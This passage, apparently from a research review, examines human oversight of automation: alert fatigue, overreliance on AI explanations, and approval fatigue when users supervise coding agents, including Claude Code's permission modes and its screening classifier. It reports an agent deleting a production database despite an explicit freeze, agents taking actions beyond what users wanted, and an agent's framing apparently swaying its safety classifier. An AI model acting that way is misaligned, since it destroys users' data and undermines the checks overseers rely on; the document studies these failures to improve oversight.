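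The explanation was valuable here because it let an expert spot the mistake. In earlier work, the same group built a model that could hide 54% of medication alerts while hiding only 0.9% of those that clinicians accepted. That is a much larger reduction, although it concerned different alerts. However, such a model does not show why it hides a particular alert. Explaining a rule to a few experts also takes far less time than explaining every alert to thousands of clinicians. Liu and colleagues used old records, so they could not tell whether clinicians would respond better to the remaining alerts.

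### Removing, ranking or explaining alerts

Some evidence suggests that people respond better when they receive fewer alerts. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 people who looked after patients using a monitor's standard alarm limits with 15 who used limits adjusted to the patients' conditions. The second group had fewer alarms and responded to a larger share of them. Across both groups, people who reported a higher workload tended to respond to fewer alarms (a correlation of −0.54). This fits overload better than a lasting decline in responsiveness. The comparison does not show whether the responses were appropriate.

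Ranking keeps every alert but makes the serious ones stand out, much as likelihood alarms do. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Paterno and colleagues in which ranking drug-interaction alerts by severity increased compliance. Of the 44 studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues, 18 covered ways to reduce alert fatigue. Common methods included selecting alerts by severity or relevance and using laboratory results or other patient information. *Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* begins with principles for reducing irrelevant alerts and keeping the underlying data accurate.

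When a computer has enough information to recognise a useless alert, removing the alert is better than explaining it. Suppose the explanation in the earlier example worked because it showed people which ward the patient was on. A rule based on the ward could remove the same 80% of false alerts, along with the same 10% of true ones. About 1,085 alerts would remain, and the same 8% of them would be true, but nobody would have to read the other 4,000. If people respond more readily when a larger share of alerts are true, the rule would also prevent some of the distrust that an explanation can only try to overcome.

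Explanations help more when the person knows something that the computer doesn't. For example, a security analyst may receive an alert that a server is sending out a large amount of data. With the added detail "to 10 new addresses, starting at 2 a.m.", the analyst can dismiss the alert if they know a colleague is moving files that night, and investigate it otherwise. No rule could safely remove this alert in advance, because the same activity might be a theft.

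For most hospital alerts, reducing the number should come before adding explanations. Explanations cannot make up for 98% of alerts being false, but they can help people a good deal once about half are true. Removing alerts, however, risks hiding true ones. Hospitals could copy a safeguard that Conklin and colleagues suggest for their submarine system, which is to record everything the software hides and have people regularly review a sample.

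## When explanations make supervision worse

In some of the experiments described so far, people did worse with extra information than without it, as nuclear operators did when an automated agent had its own displays. An explanation can do harm in three ways. Suppose a doctor uses software that reads chest X-rays, and it wrongly reports pneumonia:

- Overreliance means following an automated system when it is wrong. The doctor has doubts about the report, but the software adds a fluent paragraph of reasons and she accepts it, although she is no better able to judge whether it is right.
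- Overload occurs when an explanation takes attention that the task needs. The doctor studies the paragraph and fails to notice that the patient's oxygen level is dropping.
- False reassurance occurs when an explanation describes the system wrongly. The paragraph mentions a shadow on the left lung, but the software actually reacted to a label that one hospital puts on its films. The doctor sees something like a shadow and trusts the software more.

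Each harm requires different evidence. To show overreliance, researchers must include wrong advice in an experiment and compare how often people follow it with and without an explanation. To show overload, they must measure how well people do the rest of their job, since an explanation can take effort to understand without hurting that work. To show false reassurance, they must know what actually determined the system's output.

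### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Average accuracy can hide overreliance. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a person accepts 64 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. She makes 74 correct decisions, because she also corrects the other 10 wrong answers. With explanations, she accepts 72 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, and corrects the other 2, which again gives 74 correct decisions. But she now accepts 90% of the wrong answers instead of 50%.

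*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an early large study, found a milder version of this pattern. Its 1,626 participants did three tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as they were, so blind agreement would gain them little. In one task, people decided whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Those who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the most influential words highlighted were right 88% of the time. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. On beer reviews and law school admission questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes on their own.

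Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from AI errors, as regulators hope. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions and X-rays. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy from 73% by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points if the AI also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. The difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. The explanations gave clinicians evidence of the AI's mistake but did not restore their accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

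### What recent studies have found

Three recent analyses pool many experiments but make different comparisons. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared AI advice with and without an explanation, using 27 articles and 7,706 participants. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 older studies to see whether it mattered if people learned the right answer after each decision. The effects below are in standard deviations.

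| Analysis | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Haag | Advice with an explanation against advice alone | 0.09 |
| Haag, studies with a low risk of bias | The same | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against person alone | 0.53 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.35 |
| Berger and colleagues, explanations without feedback | The same | −0.31 |
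| Berger and colleagues, explanations with feedback | The same | 0.30 (could be zero) |

An effect of 0.09 is tiny. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would score higher than one without them about 52.5% of the time. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result from a small experiment with specialists. The 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted parts of the image. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was statistically significant. These averages show that explanations add little accuracy, but not whether overreliance rose, because gains when the AI was right may have cancelled losses when it was wrong.

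The best recent evidence for explanations comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments that included explanations (p = 0.002). They call this result exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. AI also helped people most when it was better at the task than they were, so explanations may have improved performance just by making people agree with the AI more often, even when it was wrong.

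An experiment reported in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) shows overreliance more directly. In it, 228 evaluators screened real submissions to an innovation competition. Some worked alone, some received a language model's recommendations, and others also received its written reasons. Recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding reasons made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not make their decisions better. These evaluators were especially likely to follow advice to reject an idea, including ideas that an expert panel thought should advance. The panel could also have been wrong, so some of those rejections may have been correct.

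An earlier abstract from the same project, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), suggests that reasons are most persuasive on subjective criteria. Evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often on these criteria if it gave reasons. Reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could presumably check against the submission. Evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's objections on objective criteria also overrode it more often, especially when it gave reasons, so the reasons apparently helped people who used them for checking.

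Feedback may also matter, because a person who learns the right answer each time can discover which explanations accompany bad advice. But the positive result in Berger and colleagues' analysis rests on only 24 comparisons, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. Supervisors also seldom get such prompt feedback. For example, a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may find out weeks later or not at all.

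### Prompts that make people think first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into two kinds. Some, such as explanations, are meant to help people understand the AI and its reliability. Others get people to consider the evidence for themselves. Designers call prompts that do this cognitive forcing functions. Doctors and pilots have long used similar devices, such as checklists.

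Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, but a quarter of the time it failed to recognise the ingredient that mattered. Some people saw the advice immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. These are the results for choosing which ingredient to replace:

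| | Right choice, all meals | Right choice when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Advice after a prompt to think | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The prompts reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, people who saw the advice immediately chose correctly about 72% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 67% for people with prompts. The prompts therefore made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. They are worth using where following wrong advice is much more harmful than ignoring good advice.

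People also disliked being made to think, and they tended to resist wrong advice better with the designs they trusted and liked less. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase cognitive load and worsen performance. Such prompts also interrupt work, and a 30-second wait for each of 100 alerts would take up 50 minutes of a shift.

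### The verification condition

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people overrely on AI partly because they decide that checking its advice isn't worth the effort. As with responding to an alarm, a reliable check is worthwhile when qL > v, where q is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from following wrong advice and v is the effort of checking.

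In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighted route made no difference to how often people followed wrong suggestions in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, because following a coloured line is much easier than solving a 50-by-50 maze. Writing out the same route as "left, up, right" and so on was no better than giving no explanation.

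In one study, people also followed wrong AI advice less often when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than 1 cent. The AI had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, so checking its advice was worth at most 10 cents at the higher reward and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance by making v smaller. But if it only sounds convincing, it lowers the person's estimate of q while the true error rate stays the same, and the person checks less. This suggests that a useful explanation must help the person verify the system's output. It has to point to something the person can examine independently, the examination has to be easier than doing the whole task, and the result has to look different when the system is wrong. For example, "shadow on the lower left lung" may meet these requirements because the doctor can look there, but "findings consistent with pneumonia"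 does not because it gives the doctor nothing specific to check.

The condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could see that the AI was looking at bones, but they may not have realised that this was a sign of error. A line that goes through a wall is easier to recognise as a mistake. In one version of the maze task, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody followed the wrong advice. But only 15 people saw this version, and software that could detect the crossing could also have rejected the route. A better test would measure whether people can recognise errors that the software can't detect.

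### Overload, false reassurance and unintended harm

There is less direct evidence about overload. In a study reported in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), 32 people read either short or detailed explanations of the data used to train an AI. The detailed versions took more mental effort, but people preferred them, trusted the AI more and felt they understood it better. The effort was moderate, averaging 3.5 on a 7-point scale, and hiding details until people asked for them did not reliably reduce it. The study had no reliable measure of whether people understood more. Participants made no decisions with real consequences, so the experiment with nuclear operators remains better evidence that explanations can distract people from their work.

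Experts may protect themselves from overload by not reading explanations. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviewed research in which experts found explanations frustrating and unhelpful, and so did not engage with them. This saves attention, but they also miss any explanation that would have exposed an error.

False reassurance is hard to detect because an unfaithful explanation can be plausible. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites earlier research in which an AI gave a correct decision with a flawed explanation. Most people tried to make sense of the flaw and did not doubt the decision. Misleading images were often more persuasive than mistakes in text, but people became more suspicious when the image and the text conflicted. Showing two independent explanations might therefore expose some errors, but it would give supervisors more to read.

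Researchers can test for false reassurance by replacing real explanations with false ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this for 10 cases by shuffling the reasons an AI gave for its insulin doses, without telling the doctors. If doctors are as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the reasons reassure them without informing them. Reasons written by language models especially need such tests because, as Wright notes, they may not represent the process that produced the recommendation.

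Designers can cause any of these harms by accident. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) uses its title phrase for harmful effects of explanations that nobody intended, unlike "dark patterns", which designers create to deceive. Its example is a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food. The robots acted identically, but one gave reasons in words, another only announced its actions, and the third displayed unlabelled numbers. These were its estimates of how good each possible action was, with no indication of why.

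Both people with a background in AI and people without one placed unwarranted trust in the numbers. Those with the background associated mathematics with logical thinking, and some expected to be able to use the numbers later. The others took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. Nobody could have checked the numbers against anything, so the numbers failed the verification condition completely. But the participants only watched and gave opinions, so the study doesn't show that they would have followed the robot into danger.

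Ehsan and Riedl suggest explanations that prompt reflection, for example with questions about what would happen under different conditions. Anik and Bunt propose labeling explanations with what they do not establish, and recommend that every explanation include a next step, such as inspecting the relevant data. Including a next step seems more promising, because people can learn to ignore warning labels too.

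### Overreliance and alert fatigue in one shift

A supervisor usually deals with several automated systems, and can over-rely on one while suffering alert fatigue with another. These look like too much trust and too little, and for a single piece of advice they are opposite errors, but both can come from not checking. Suppose a doctor uses diagnostic software that is right 95% of the time and a prescribing system whose alerts are true 2% of the time. Late in a long shift, she stops checking either of them, accepts every diagnosis and dismisses every alert. She is right about 95% of the diagnoses and 98% of the alerts, but she misses the wrong diagnoses and the true alerts, which are the cases where she was needed.

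Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead develop general rules about when to follow an AI. Such rules could lead a doctor both to accept a computer's diagnoses too readily and to dismiss alerts she should heed. Telling her to trust computers less might make her question the diagnoses, but it would give her another reason to dismiss the alerts.

Sometimes a person both fails to respond properly to an alert and relies on the automation when they shouldn't, in a single action. A driver using Level 2 automation may at first put her hands back on the wheel whenever the car reminds her. After hundreds of reminders on empty roads, she starts to ignore them because the car seems to steer well enough. If the car then steers wrongly, she is also relying on it when she shouldn't.

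A supervisor's trust in a system can change during a shift. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, so that the user rejects good advice less often without accepting bad advice much more often. The system would need a good estimate of that trust, or it would give supporting explanations to users who already accept its advice too readily.

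Studies of alert fatigue mostly count dismissed alerts, and studies of overreliance count accepted advice, so they don't show how often the same person both dismisses true alerts and accepts wrong advice. A hospital could find out by reviewing both kinds of error from the same shifts. If both become more common towards the end of a shift, the clinicians are probably checking less. If one becomes more common as the other becomes rarer, the cause is more likely a change in their general trust.

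## Approving the actions of AI agents

Someone who approves an AI agent's request without reading it dismisses an alert and accepts a machine's proposal with the same click. Coding agents use a language model to write software, edit files and run commands on the user's computer. They make many requests for approval, which puts their users at risk of alert fatigue. Users are also at risk of mode confusion, because the agents usually run in one of several modes that differ in what the agent may do without asking.

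### The modes of one coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, it has six modes:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files in the project and run commands that only read |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project |
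| Plan | Read files, run commands to explore and write a plan, but not edit the source code |
| Auto | Most things, though a second model (the "classifier") reviews riskier actions |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or what the user has approved in advance; the program refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything, with no review |

Sessions in a terminal now start in auto mode unless a setting or an organisation's rules prevent it. Earlier versions started in Manual.

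A status bar shows the current mode, and pressing Shift+Tab switches to the next one. But when the agent has presented a finished plan and is waiting for an answer, Shift+Tab approves the plan and the agent starts editing. Word processors caused mode errors in the same way, because the same key did different things in different modes.

Answering a prompt can also change the mode. When the agent asks to run a command, one answer is "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A tired user who picks this out of habit approves one command and also stops most later prompts. If she doesn't notice, she may take the lack of prompts to mean that the agent is doing nothing risky, like the driver who looks away at Level 2 because she expects a warning. Alert fatigue can therefore cause mode confusion, and asking about the mode in a separate question would make this less likely.

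### A user who thinks the agent is only planning

Suppose a user asks the agent to deal with duplicate entries in a customer file. He thinks the agent is in plan mode and will only propose a method, but he has pressed Shift+Tab once too often and put it in auto mode, so it merges the entries. His mistaken belief about the mode is mode confusion, his request is a mode error, and the altered file is an automation surprise.

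A second user correctly reads "plan mode on" but thinks the agent will only read files, when it can also run commands. With the usual settings, the classifier reviews these commands and the user sees no prompt. If she has made the bypass mode available in that session, almost nothing checks the commands, and Claude Code still tells the agent not to edit but no longer blocks edits. The status bar shows the same label in both cases. She knows which mode is on but is wrong about what it does, which is also mode confusion if her mistake could cause harm.

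A third user knows that the agent is in auto mode and types "only plan for now", an instruction that the agent can disobey. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how an agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database despite an explicit freeze. If the user knows that the agent might ignore his instruction and it does, the agent has failed, but he is not mode-confused. If he thinks the instruction makes it impossible for the agent to act, he has a false belief about how the system behaves and would meet the formal definition of mode confusion.

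In Claude Code, the classifier treats such an instruction as a reason to block actions. However, it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and the instruction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation. The restriction is then like a hidden mode that ends by itself, while the status bar shows "auto mode on" throughout. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a "deny rule", which blocks an action in every mode and so protects even a user who is wrong about the mode.

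Some designers have removed the planning mode. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that sometimes got stuck in this mode and could not edit anything until a person intervened. Its designers moved planning to a helper program whose tools are all read-only. The main agent now has a single mode, and the user approves the plan or asks for changes.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

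*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and that answering so many prompts leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Like a high override rate, this figure fits careless clicking, but also requests that were nearly all harmless. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, g the share of good requests that a user approves, and u the share of bad ones that the user approves. The overall approval rate is

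(1 − b)g + bu.

Suppose 1 request in 100 is bad. An approval rate of 93% could come from a user who refuses every bad request and approves 93.9% of the good ones, or from a user who approves every bad request and 92.9% of the good ones. Safety depends on the share of bad requests approved, u, but when bad requests are rare, the overall rate gives almost no information about u. A single average also can't show alert fatigue, which involves a decline over time.

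Developers' own accounts are better evidence of a decline. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One developer they interviewed complained that having to click every 10 seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

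Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues also cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some may have moved from approving actions to watching the agent work.

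### Whether people catch bad requests

A few experiments have measured u directly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the task, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond it. People who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the others. The seven included calling the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind and 88% allowed. Without that action, the 40% falls to 32%.

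*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, but the agent built the file from the full invoice records. Nobody could tell this from the request alone.

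Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction like this one. Each group of 20 saw a different prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
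| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The last prompt summed up what the action would do, for example that it would send the auditor a file built from raw invoice records, and cited the log entries that showed this. People could check the statement without reading the whole log, as the verification condition requires. The effect of the statement itself is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 more. The statement made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps.

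Unsafe requests are surely much rarer in ordinary use than in the experiment. If 1 request in 100 were unsafe and people behaved the same way, those shown the short description would approve 91% of all requests, close to Anthropic's 93%, but also more than half of the unsafe ones. Over 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, people shown prompts that state consequences would refuse about three more unsafe requests and about 58 more harmless ones than those shown the short description, and would spend nearly five more hours deciding.

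Neither experiment tested a risk label or the agent's own reasons for its request. Those reasons might mislead the person reviewing it. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what users wanted when it could also read the agent's messages and command results. The company suspects that the agent's framing may have influenced the classifier. People might be less easily influenced, but the earlier studies of overreliance suggest otherwise.

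### Learning from a user's earlier decisions

A permission assistant tries to predict what the user would decide, so that it can answer some requests itself. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an AI agent could share in situations such as booking a flight. They then built an assistant that predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones and those of similar people.

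The assistant's overall accuracy was 85.1%. It was right 66.9% of the time when it had no earlier decisions from the user, and decisions from just one to four earlier tasks improved its accuracy by 10.8%. When it answered only the cases it was confident about and left the rest undecided, it was right 94.4% of the time.

These figures measure agreement with the user, which is useful only if the user decided well. The study's participants were considering imagined situations. In daily use, an assistant that learns from hundreds of hurried clicks might predict that its user would approve everything. The hospital model that recommended hiding suicide alerts from staff who seldom accepted them had the same weakness. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. Users would also need to review the assistant's decisions periodically, including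 those it made without requesting approval.

### What each remedy leaves to the person

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the results. Most remedies for approval fatigue shift effort from one of these to another.

To reduce the number of approval prompts, a user can approve a whole plan instead of every step, or let the agent edit freely and inspect the changes later. The user must then find mistakes in finished work, which is difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the standard checks did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, and in 79% of the cases they failed to fix, they were highly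 confident in the result. Most had made some further check, but often a general one, such as asking the agent to check its own code. They caught half of the defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This may mean that vigilance fades quickly, but the comparison included only six people.

Turning prompts off entirely leaves even more to later review, when the damage may already be permanent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not its effect. These are reports of failures, so they don't show how often automatic approval works well.

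Limits set in advance can work well, but only if people are willing to use strict ones. They require the person to foresee what the agent might do and commit to an answer. Another group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task. Overall, they blocked 40% of such actions, while the group that had to review every action blocked 60%. Yet the two groups felt similarly in control. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two of the seven unnecessary actions without affecting the task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

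**Automatic screening.** In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, nearly all of which were presumably harmless. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Someone had refused or later flagged each of the 52, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since changed the default classifier, so its error rates may be different now.

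If 1 action in 1,000 were bad, only about one in six of the classifier's blocks would be correct. That would be a poor alarm for a person, but the agent receives most of the false alarms and tries another approach. The program asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The user still has to decide which tasks are safe enough for auto mode, and answer the rare prompts after long stretches without any. Anthropic acknowledges that screening is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. How screening compares with review by typical users is unknown, and researchers would need to give both the same requests to find out.

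Screening that passes doubtful cases to a person also depends on the person's answers. For a third group in Yan's experiment, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other 10, including all seven that went beyond the task. The group approved 46% of those seven, no better than people who judged all 18 actions. But the session lasted about 11 minutes, so it could not show whether fewer prompts prevent fatigue over weeks.

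**Prompts that state consequences** leave the whole decision to the person but spare them much of the work of reconstructing what the agent has done. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in current products show just a raw command on one line. But the software has to work out the consequence correctly. In a separate test, the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to do this identified 107 of 120 violations. It reported too little evidence to judge six others and missed the remaining seven, about which a user would get no warning. Such prompts also take about twice as long to read as a short description, so they suit a few consequential actions, such as deleting data or sending it to someone else, better than hundreds of routine ones.
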